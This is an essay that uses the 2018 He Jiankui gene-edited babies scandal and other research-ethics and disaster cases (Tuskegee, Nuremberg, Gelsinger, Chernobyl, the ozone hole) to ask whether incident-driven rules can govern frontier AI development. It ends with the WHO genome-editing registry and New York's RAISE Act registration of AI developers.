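# Whether scandal-driven research ethics reforms can govern frontier AI development

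## The 2018 gene-edited babies case and the rules it broke

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. They were the first gene-edited children. Scientists and officials in China and abroad condemned the experiment. Over the next few years China rewrote its rules on such research, and international bodies proposed their own. Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). They can write strict rules for dangerous research in advance or wait until a scandal forces them to, and the gene-editing case is a well-documented example of waiting.

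Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen point. The usual tool is CRISPR, an inexpensive and easy-to-use cutting system that biologists adapted from bacteria in 2012. Somatic editing alters a patient's body cells, such as the blood cells of someone with sickle cell disease, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so children can inherit the change and pass it on. When the aim is a pregnancy, scientists also call it heritable genome editing. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) uses "germline editing" only for laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy, while the scientific summits of 2015 and 2018 used the term whether or not a pregnancy followed. The law usually draws its line at pregnancy, when an edited embryo is no longer just a research sample and may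 become a person who never agreed to the experiment.

### The experiment

He Jiankui (He is the family name) earned a doctorate at Rice University under the bioengineering professor Michael Deem, then worked at Stanford for Stephen Quake, an inventor of DNA-sequencing methods. In 2012 he set up a laboratory in Shenzhen and a sequencing company, Direct Genomics. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), published in the journal *Science*, reconstructs what followed. He Jiankui was not a physician. *First gene-edited babies claimed in China* (Marchione, 2018), the Associated Press (AP) story that announced the births, reported that neither he nor Deem had experience running clinical trials.

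He Jiankui's project began in June 2016 and targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. A few people naturally lack working copies of the gene and resist the virus, and He hoped that disabling it in an embryo would give a child the same resistance. He enrolled eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, recruiting them through Baihualin, a Beijing AIDS advocacy group.

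He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV, offering them free fertility treatment and a child less likely to catch the virus later in life. The editing was not meant to protect the embryos from their fathers' virus, since drugs already controlled the men's infections and clinics can wash sperm to remove HIV before fertilisation. The free treatment may well have been the stronger draw. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, according to *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), an account of the official inquiry by the state news agency Xinhua. The team evaded the ban by sending other people to take the blood tests.

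On 10 June 2017 two couples came to the university, where He Jiankui and a postdoctoral researcher took them through the consent forms in a meeting of about 50 minutes. The forms wrongly described the project as an "AIDS vaccine development" programme, and one said it might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". He Jiankui told the AP that he had told participants that nobody had tried embryo editing before and that it carried risks. He acknowledged that he had not warned them that he might pause everyone else's attempts once one couple succeeded. Deem sat in on the meeting and later told the AP he "absolutely" thought the couples understood the risks. Deem's lawyers afterwards said that he had not met the parents of the edited children.

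How the project got its ethics approval is still unclear. On 7 March 2017, He Jiankui applied to the ethics committee of the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital, promising babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. The application carries seven signatures. The committee's chair, Lin Zhitong, was a hospital administrator and a former director of He Jiankui's company, Direct Genomics. When the story broke, the hospital said that no such committee meeting had taken place and that it suspected forgery. Investigators in Guangdong province agreed that the certificate was fake, and the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) adds that He Jiankui had the documents forged through other parties. But Cohen points out that the investigators published no evidence, and Lin had defended the project to the AP before the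 scandal, saying, "We think this is ethical." Zou and colleagues, writing six years later, still describe a committee that broke the regulations, which differs from the hospital's account that no meeting took place.

The ethics approval reflects badly on the oversight system whether it was real or forged. If it was real, a man with past business ties to the applicant chaired the panel that granted it. If it was forged, the project went ahead on a fake document. HarMoniCare was not among the four hospitals that, by He Jiankui's account, supplied embryos or took part in the pregnancy attempts, and some staff at those hospitals did not know what the research was. Xinhua's account of the inquiry does not mention anyone calling HarMoniCare to check the approval.

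By He Jiankui's figures, the team successfully edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 of them in six attempts before a woman became pregnant with twins. She gave birth in October 2018 to the girls known as Lulu and Nana. A second woman was pregnant by the time of the announcement, five couples did not conceive and one dropped out. The results were poor even on the experiment's own terms. He Jiankui reported that one twin had both copies of CCR5 altered and the other only one, which leaves a person open to HIV. He said he had known this before the transfer. For that child, the gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru told the AP, "there really was almost nothing to be gained". *After last week's shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2018) reported that researchers who later went through the data thought both girls had at least one normal copy. The procedure still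 carried risks. CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, an embryo can end up with a mix of edited and unedited cells, and people without working CCR5 are more vulnerable to West Nile virus and to dying of flu.

### The people who knew

He Jiankui told many people about his work before the news broke, although many commentators called him a rogue, which suggests he acted alone and in secret. Ryan Ferrell, the public relations specialist he hired, counted about five dozen people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Ferrell called them the "circle of trust". George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not among them, remarked to Cohen that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company".

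Their reactions ranged from alarm to congratulation, sometimes in the same person. Quake says he advised against the experiment and, when his former postdoc would not listen, urged him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory channels. When Quake heard of the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate on the Direct Genomics advisory board, objected that the editing met no real medical need and risked the child's health, and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Steve Lombardi, a consultant, thought the technique was too crude to be safe but still approached investors about a related business. Yu Jun, a co-founder of the Beijing Genomics Institute, attended the June 2017 consent meeting but says he was chatting with Deem about something else.

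Two Stanford academics tried to talk He Jiankui out of creating gene-edited babies. William Hurlbut, a physician and bioethicist, tried over several conversations. Matthew Porteus, a paediatrician who had helped write the main American report on human genome editing, spent about 45 minutes in January 2018 telling He that the plan was wrong and he must stop. Porteus assumed his warning had worked, but the team had already transferred a first edited embryo, without success. "My regret is I didn't go public," Porteus told Cohen that December.

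Any of these people could have written to the university in Shenzhen, which says it was unaware of the research. Most of them seem to have treated the matter as private advice between colleagues. There was also no obvious office to write to. In *Governing with public engagement*, Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues (2024) recommend creating an agency under the World Health Organization that would take anonymous "expressions of concern" and pass them to national authorities. Such an agency might have helped, though people who said nothing to the university might not have reported to the agency either.

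### How the news came out

He Jiankui planned to go public a month or two after the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing, which was to open in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018. A journal paper and an exclusive AP story were to appear together. On 8 November, long after the trial had begun, he entered it in an official Chinese registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found the documents, and his article *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) appeared on 25 November, early on the 26th in China. Regalado could show that the team had run genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, but not whether anyone had given birth. He Jiankui then let the AP publish its story about the twins, and he and Ferrell put five unfinished videos on YouTube.

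A journalist reading a database was the first outsider to expose the trial, about a month after the birth. After the story broke, the university disowned the work, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning it that same day, and on 29 November the government ordered the team to stop, according to a caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

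He Jiankui still spoke at the summit as scheduled. On 28 November he presented his data to a packed hall and more than a million online viewers, and revealed the second pregnancy. Immediately afterwards, David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired the organising committee, said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The National Academies' closing *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) lists four problems with the work: an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, a failure to protect the research subjects, and a lack of transparency throughout.

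### The rules in force in 2018

The ban on what He Jiankui did was in ministry rules, not in a statute. The AP was therefore right to report that China had outlawed human cloning but not specifically gene editing, and the Guangdong investigators were right to say that regulations explicitly banned his actions. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* sets out the texts.

The first was a set of ethics guidelines for embryonic stem cell research, which the science and health ministries issued in 2003. The guidelines let researchers genetically modify human embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but forbade implanting them in a human or an animal. Hospitals and institutes doing this research had to set up their own ethics committees to review it. The guidelines contained no penalties.

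The second was the health ministry's 2001 measures on assisted reproduction, which were slightly stronger. Only institutions with government approval could offer fertility treatment, and they had to obtain informed consent. The technical standards attached to the measures prohibited genetic manipulation of human embryos for reproduction. A medical institution that broke the rules faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, about US$4,300, and the people responsible faced administrative punishment. On its face, the fine applied to the clinic, so a university scientist who brought his project to other people's clinics had little to fear from it.

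A third rule, in force from December 2016, required ethics review for all biomedical research on humans. He Jiankui applied to HarMoniCare three months later, so he evidently knew he needed a certificate.

The measures on assisted reproduction mentioned possible prosecution, but China's Criminal Law contained no crime that matched what He Jiankui had done. The court that jailed him in December 2019 therefore had to convict him of practising medicine without a licence. Townsend (2020), in *Human genome editing*, infers that a team with medical licences might have been allowed to do the same thing, or at least that no rule would have covered it. This goes too far, because the technical standards would still have forbidden it. But the penalty would have been administrative, with a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan rather than the 3 million yuan the court imposed.

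China was unusual in banning human germline editing through guidelines, which are easier to amend than legislation and harder to enforce. Liu's *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (2020) cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned it by legislation and four (China, India, Ireland and Japan) by guidelines. Nine were ambiguous, and the United States was in a category of its own. In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), the Chinese bioethicists Qiu Renzong, Lei Ruipeng and Zhai Xiaomei call the old rules "a very weak disincentive". They also point out that nothing obliged He Jiankui to publish his animal experiments, and argue that colleagues would have known to watch him if he had.

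Beyond China there were only norms. The first international summit, co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, closed in December 2015 with a statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). It said it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the particular use was appropriate. Even then, any clinical use would need regulatory oversight. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was more permissive, concluding that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague".

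Scholars disagree about whether that softer line encouraged He Jiankui. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son, thinks the committee shares the blame because it failed to draw a bright enough line. What He Jiankui told the summit's organisers over dinner on 26 November lends this some support: "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." Alta Charo, a bioethicist who was at the dinner, asks in reply whether anyone believes a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, would have stopped him. His earlier words favour Charo, because they show he knew the norm. At a small meeting in California in January 2017, he told leading CRISPR researchers that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". He applied to HarMoniCare five weeks later.

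A clearer statement would therefore probably have changed little. Each safeguard depended on He Jiankui reporting his work truthfully, or on someone with the power to refuse it looking closely, and nobody with that power looked. The people who did know about the work had no power over him. As Baltimore told Cohen, "we had no authority to stop him."

### From embryos to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those a company uses only internally. The companies that build these models also do much of the research into what they can do, and some of that research is itself dangerous. Incident-triggered governance means making or tightening rules only after a visible harm or breach, while anticipatory governance means making them beforehand, based on forecasts, tests or analogy. Barlevy and colleagues tried a version of anticipatory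 governance on genome editing. They interviewed thirty experts, wrote scenarios of plausible futures, presented these to 150 members of the American public and used the answers to develop policy proposals. They did this after the 2018 scandal, when calls for public engagement had increased.

Whether scandal-driven rules can govern dangerous AI research depends on at least two conditions that held in 2018 but may not hold for AI. Someone outside the project found out while the trial was still small, and the direct harm fell on a handful of families, which left governments time to respond.

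In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge concede that their 2015 statement failed to stop He Jiankui, and they are reluctant to credit such statements with the apparent absence of further attempts. Given that failure, their proposal for the use of AI in research is modest. They still recommend guiding principles as a first step, while allowing that "more stringent governance may be necessary".

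Legislators have already gone further. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 also covers large frontier developers and will require them to have independent audits. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

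## How a scandal becomes a rule

Reforms that follow a research scandal tend to pass through the same six steps. A journalist or an unhappy insider discloses what happened. Colleagues and officials condemn it, usually within days. A government or university opens an inquiry into how it happened. Experts and campaigners propose reforms, many of them older than the scandal. Legislators or ministries turn some of these into rules. Then attention fades, and any problem still unresolved can stay that way for decades.

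The He Jiankui affair went through the first two steps in a day, but the steps do not always come in this order. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in under seven weeks, while the commission that investigated the attacks started more than a year later. Legislators in a hurry use the ideas they already have. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) points out that the American right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

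### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, built a theory around this kind of timing in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams that run largely independently of each other. The problem stream consists of the conditions that people in government think need action. The policy stream consists of the solutions specialists have worked out. The strongest of these are technically viable and easy to implement, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide.

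Someone usually has to prepare the solution before the policy window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch. They add that many windows open but most close unused.

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, for disasters but also for powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland narrowed it to something researchers could measure. He defined it as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a definable place or community, or reveals possible future harm to one, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same moment. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, restates this definition. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing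 events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

Research scandals fit this definition because the disclosure is sudden, though the harm may have gone on for decades. An abusive experiment puts no pressure on anyone unless someone exposes it.

There is no agreed figure for how often focusing events change policy, but the evidence suggests they seldom do. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to produce the mobilisation that would change an agenda, and that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change. More often, pressure builds over several events. One clear exception is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

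*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test. It compared the natural disasters that 85 countries suffered in 2007–2011 with each country's long-run average, counting events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. It then checked whether the countries' policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015. Most countries reported progress, but those that had suffered unusually badly reported no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

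The measure is crude because governments graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. Japan's score did not change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, even though the country shut down all its nuclear reactors. Unlike most scandals, floods and earthquakes also have no culprit. The study is still useful evidence because it includes the countries where nothing changed, and most earlier work had looked at only one or a few cases.

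Attention can also push policy in an unexpected direction. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found that in US states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else, but Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security. Birkland attributes this narrower response to the limits on what Congress can legislate about.

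### Nuremberg

Germany had rules on human experiments before the Nazi doctors broke them, and those rules also came out of a scandal. In 1929 and 1930, 251 newborn babies in Lübeck received an oral tuberculosis vaccine, and 72 of them died of the disease. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) describes how the deaths led to national guidelines on experiments and new treatments in 1931. Within a decade or so, doctors were carrying out murderous experiments in the concentration camps.

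After the war, an American military court in Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them physicians, for those experiments and convicted 16. Several of the doctors argued that no law or accepted statement separated legal experiments from illegal ones, despite the 1931 guidelines. Leo Alexander, an American physician working with the prosecution, responded in April 1947 with a memorandum that defined legitimate research in six points. The judges expanded these to ten in their August verdict, and the ten became the Nuremberg Code. Its central requirement is the subject's voluntary consent.

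The Nuremberg Code appeared quickly, about two years after the war ended, but *Evolution of informed consent in research* notes that no nation has ever officially adopted it as law. It also left out people who cannot consent. According to *The genesis of informed consent in the context of medical research ethics*, the drafters considered a clause protecting mentally ill patients but dropped it, and the Code had correspondingly little effect on research around the world. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki extended the principles to children and others unable to consent, but not until 1964, and it too was only a guideline.

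The Code had little binding force, even in the United States, whose judges had written it. In February 1953 the Secretary of Defense adopted it for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, but in a top-secret document, according to a text at the National Security Archive. Investigators later had to ask how many researchers had known of the policy. From 1944 to 1974 the government sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people, according to the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*. Not all of them were dangerous, but most of that period came after the Code.

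The Japanese army's Unit 731 carried out biological warfare experiments on Chinese prisoners during the Second World War. The crimes were comparable to those in the German camps, but they did not lead to a code of research ethics. The United States helped conceal the experiments, and Congress did not call for the release of the records until 2000.

### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The study enrolled 399 men with the disease and 201 without it. Researchers told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood" but gave them no treatment for syphilis, even after penicillin had proved effective in the 1940s. Officials reviewed the study several times, last in 1969, and each time chose to continue it.

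The study was known within medicine, since the researchers had published results in journals from 1936 onwards. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, objected internally from 1966 without success. He eventually went to the press, and Jean Heller's story for the Associated Press appeared on 25 July 1972. As with He Jiankui, many informed people had known, but their knowledge had little effect until a reporter made it public.

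Ethics review, the main solution, also already existed. Homedes and Ugalde (2025), in *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?*, note that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had required a review panel's approval for its in-house clinical research since 1953. In 1966, the Public Health Service, which ran the Tuskegee study, extended the requirement to research it funded at other institutions.

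A month after Heller's story, the health department appointed an advisory panel, which delivered its final report in April 1973. According to the National Library of Medicine, the department officially ended the study a month later, though other accounts date the decision to November 1972. Either way, the government took months to stop a study it was running itself.

In *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, Capron (2017) infers that Congress did not trust the department to deal with the matter alone, because the National Research Act of July 1974 set up a national commission and required it to report to Congress as well as to the department. The department had issued binding regulations six weeks earlier. The Act came nearly two years after the exposure, about as long as China later took to make implanting edited embryos a crime. In 1978 the commission produced the Belmont Report, which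 rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and maximising benefit) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, became compulsory for studies that the department supported.

The regulations still had large gaps. Coverage depended on federal funding, so much privately funded research was exempt. Other federal agencies kept their own rules until 1991, when 16 departments and agencies adopted a common policy, ten years after a presidential commission had recommended one. The health department planned special protections for several vulnerable groups and adopted all of them except those for people in mental institutions, a group the Nuremberg drafters had also left out.

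Injured volunteers also did not gain a right to compensation. A panel urged it again in 2011, according to Global Issues' *U.S.: Greater Oversight Urged for Human Research in Wake of Scandal* (2011), and Capron wrote in 2017 that federal research offices had failed to act on it for four decades. Compensation is expensive, and public anger about Tuskegee centred on deception and neglect, which consent forms and review committees seemed to address.

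### Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy already had more oversight than most medical research when it had its own scandal. An NIH committee, set up during the debates about genetic engineering that led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, had discussed proposed trials in public for years. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was not expected to benefit him. He died on 17 September 1999, four days after doctors infused him with a virus carrying a corrective gene.

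Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had treated him even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. The team had also failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar treatment. The NIH then asked other teams using this type of virus for their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported immediately, although NIH rules required immediate reporting.

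Regulators responded within nine months because they could use powers they already had. The FDA halted the university's gene-therapy trials in January 2000, and in March it and the NIH announced closer monitoring of such trials. In June the government moved the office that protects research subjects out of the NIH, which funds much of the research, and into the health department proper. Regulators did less about financial conflicts of interest. The university and James Wilson, who led the research institute behind the trial, both held shares in a company that stood to profit from the work. The department's guidance on such conflicts came out in 2004 and was not binding.

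### Disasters and treaties

Research scandals mostly change national rules, so industrial and environmental shocks, some of which produced treaties, are a better comparison for dangers that cross borders. People who work on AI policy often call the events they expect to have this effect "warning shots", meaning events that make a much larger future risk credible without being catastrophes themselves. Three Mile Island fits that description, but Chernobyl doesn't because it was a catastrophe.

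Five conditions seem to favour an international agreement: an institution can bring governments together and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests roughly align, and a solution is ready to use. Four cases compare as follows.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
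| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | Partly | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | Weak | Partly | Non-binding action plan |

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation and, by all accounts, killed nobody. It led to better training for operators and a new industry body that inspected plants. Birkland cites research that dates the collapse in the growth of American nuclear power to about 1974, though people often attribute it to the accident. He also describes how the industry presented the accident as a success because the backup systems had held. Other governments studied the reports and concluded that the problem was American. In 1982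 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, began offering safety reviews to countries that requested them. By 1985 it had also written voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases and on emergency help.

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and negotiators could work from the previous year's guidelines. But the conventions covered only what happens after an accident, and a binding treaty on running reactors safely came in 1994.

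Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was there to respond to both, yet in 2011 its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the 1994 treaty, but the United States and others resisted, and Switzerland had to settle for a declaration in 2015. Most of the harm had fallen on Japan. Some governments still made drastic changes at home. Germany, for example, decided to close all its reactors.

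The ozone hole is the case people cite most often as a success, but it fits the conditions less well than its reputation suggests. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery of the hole, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in CFCs in 1987. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of historical incidents and the policies that followed, credits the discovery with both agreements, although the convention came before its publication.

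Governments signed even the Montreal Protocol before the cause of the ozone hole was clear. They signed it on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before scientists announced results from research flights that firmly tied the hole to CFCs. By then, the United Nations Environment Programme had spent years on the problem, the American government favoured a strong treaty, and the chemical industry had begun to accept limits. DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international controls in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes.

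A clear cause therefore helps but is not essential. All four cases had an existing institution, so that can't explain why they ended differently. Such an institution may well be necessary, though, and AI has nothing like the IAEA. Cross-border harm and political alignment match the outcomes best. Political alignment is the weaker explanation, because observers usually judge it afterwards, by whether governments agreed.

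The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that cross-border harm is not enough to produce strong international rules unless governments are aligned. It killed millions of people worldwide, and the World Health Organization could convene governments. They still took more than three years to negotiate the 2025 pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The case of the gene-edited babies looks more like Three Mile Island, in that the culprit was known, the harm stayed inside one country and no treaty followed.

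This is not a proper test of the five conditions, because they come from the same few cases they are supposed to explain. Almost any list of five could be made to fit so few cases.

### The scandals that led nowhere

Histories of research ethics have a similar weakness, because they start from existing rules and look back for the scandals behind them. Montgomery (2016), in *Bioethics as a Governance Practice*, counts "response to scandal" among the narratives that legitimate ethics oversight, which is a reason to be careful with it. This narrative makes reform look like the natural result of exposing a scandal.

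Exposure often led to much less. In 1964 it came out that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Hearings and lawsuits followed, and more hospitals set up review committees. But AI Impacts notes that the NIH avoided responsibility, and Congress passed no law on research ethics for another ten years. In 1966 the Harvard physician Henry Beecher reported that he had judged 12 of 100 consecutive studies in an excellent journal to be unethical. If that rate was typical, there were far more potential scandals than the few that textbooks repeat. To estimate how often a scandal produces a rule, researchers would need to compile a list like Beecher's without regard to what happened next, then count the cases that changed anything. Nobody seems to have made that count for medical research.

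## Registries of research

In March 2019, less than four months after He Jiankui's announcement, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the organisation to start a registry of research on human genome editing. A registry is an official list where researchers or companies record their work. This one took little work to set up because WHO already collected records of clinical trials from around the world. Governments have since started compiling lists for AI. New York will require the largest developers to register by 1 January 2027, and the European Union requires companies to notify it of their largest models.

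### How a trial reaches the WHO list

Scientists enter a trial in a national or other "primary" registry, such as the Chinese one that He Jiankui used, rather than filing directly with WHO. The form has 24 standard items, including the trial's funder, the treatment it tests and the planned number of participants. The primary registries send their records to WHO's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform, a search portal for trials of every kind. WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry* is a filtered view of that portal, showing trials whose records mention genome editing.

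A trial can be missing from the list for two reasons. If the team doesn't register it in its home country, WHO receives no record of it. If the record doesn't describe the editing in terms that the filter searches for, the trial appears in the portal but not on the list. WHO also warns users that it does not endorse the trials or take responsibility for the accuracy of the records.

The committee planned the registry in two phases. In August 2019 it agreed to a pilot covering somatic and germline clinical trials. The second phase was to add laboratory research on human embryos, and on germline cells if scientists would use the resulting eggs or sperm to create embryos, even when nobody intended a pregnancy.

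WHO does not seem to have launched the second phase. Its *Human Genome Editing Registry* page still describes that phase in the future tense. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, July 2026) still described a registry of clinical trials.

The missing phase, laboratory work on embryos, could give early warning because it normally comes before any attempt at a pregnancy. He Jiankui's project had been running for a year when the first couples came to sign consent forms. If he had entered his work in a registry of embryo research, outsiders might have had that year to object.

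### What the records contain

The most detailed check of the registry is a 2022 study, *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials*. Its investigators searched the WHO list in November 2020 and compared it with two published reviews of the field. They found 122 records and discarded 41, mostly duplicates, laboratory studies and trials that did not edit people's cells as a treatment. The WHO search had missed 13 of the remaining 81 trials. All 13 had registration numbers, so their teams had declared them and the filter was probably at fault.

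Teams had registered 68% of the trials before starting them. They registered the rest late or gave no clear evidence of registering them on time. In an earlier study of 10,500 randomised trials in all fields, 42% were registered before they started. Many entries also lacked details. Only 13 of the 81 gave the number or date of an ethics committee's approval, and 33 did not name the type of editing tool.

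Safety information was scarcer still. By May 2021, three trials had posted results, and one of those reported serious adverse events. This was partly because only 33 trials had reached their completion date by then and American reporting rules exempt the earliest phase of testing. Posted results could also mislead. In one trial of edited immune cells for lung cancer, the registry recorded no deaths, while the journal article reported that 11 of the 12 patients had died within two years as their tumours progressed. The treatment may not have contributed to those deaths, but someone reading only the registry would not have known about them.

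Borham and colleagues more recently counted 93 studies registered since 2015, 48 of them since 2021. This suggests that scientists are still registering studies, at a slightly faster rate than before. But these figures leave only 45 registrations from 2015 to 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the 68 eligible trials that the 2022 study found through the WHO portal by November 2020. Some of the 68 may date from before 2015, and the two teams probably searched differently. The counts depend on search terms and can't show how much genome editing is going on.

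### He Jiankui's own entry

The only germline trial among the 81 in the 2022 study was He Jiankui's. He filed its registry entry about 17 months after the consent meeting, and Antonio Regalado's article followed 17 days later. Without the entry, He would probably have kept to his plan to announce the births later, alongside a journal paper.

He may have registered because of that paper. Leading medical journals generally refuse to publish unregistered trials, so a scientist who wants credit has a reason to declare the work eventually. The rule gives no such reason to a clinic that sells a procedure privately and has no paper to publish.

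The registry led to the trial being exposed slightly sooner, but still too late for the twins. It helped only because He Jiankui described the trial truthfully and a reporter was looking. The record now lists the trial as withdrawn because "the original applicants cannot provide the IPD [individual participant data] for reviewing".

Unlike an ethical norm, a registry can let institutions act against a scientist without first proving that an experiment was dangerous. The WHO committee declared that failing to register relevant work "must be considered as a fundamental violation" of responsible science, and a university or journal that accepts this can act on the omission alone. But WHO attaches no penalty to failing to register, and Borham and colleagues point out that registration with WHO is voluntary and that no independent global body checks whether scientists comply.

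A registry also cannot find work that nobody has declared. When the committee published its wider recommendations in July 2021, it accepted that WHO would struggle to monitor genome editing as the tools became cheaper and easier to use. Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) reports that Robin Lovell-Badge, a committee member, described cases in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey where scientists planning controversial experiments had come under pressure not to proceed. Lovell-Badge wanted a formal channel for whistle-blowers, which would at least give people like those in He Jiankui's "circle of trust" somewhere to report what they know.

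The committee also worried that a registry could make bad research look respectable. Some stem cell clinics had registered planned procedures as if they were properly approved trials. A patient who finds a clinic's treatment in an official database may reasonably assume that somebody has vetted it. The committee therefore wanted WHO to make sure that an ethics committee had approved every genome-editing study in the registry. The 2022 study found that 68 of 81 trial records gave neither a number nor a date for the ethics approval, so most records did not allow that check.

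### Registering AI developers

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a register of companies. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not have to mention any models. The company must renew it every two years or when something material changes, and the state will publish the list of companies.

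The duty to register begins with development, so a company can't wait until it has something to sell. This improves on WHO's voluntary pilot, and companies that fail to register face a daily fine. But the law's $500 million revenue test counts only the previous calendar year, so a start-up with billions from investors and no sales would not have to register, however powerful its model. The Act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities, even though He Jiankui was a university scientist.

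The state has only recently set up the office that will run the register. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its online portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). It is too early to know how well the office, the portal or the enforcement unit works.

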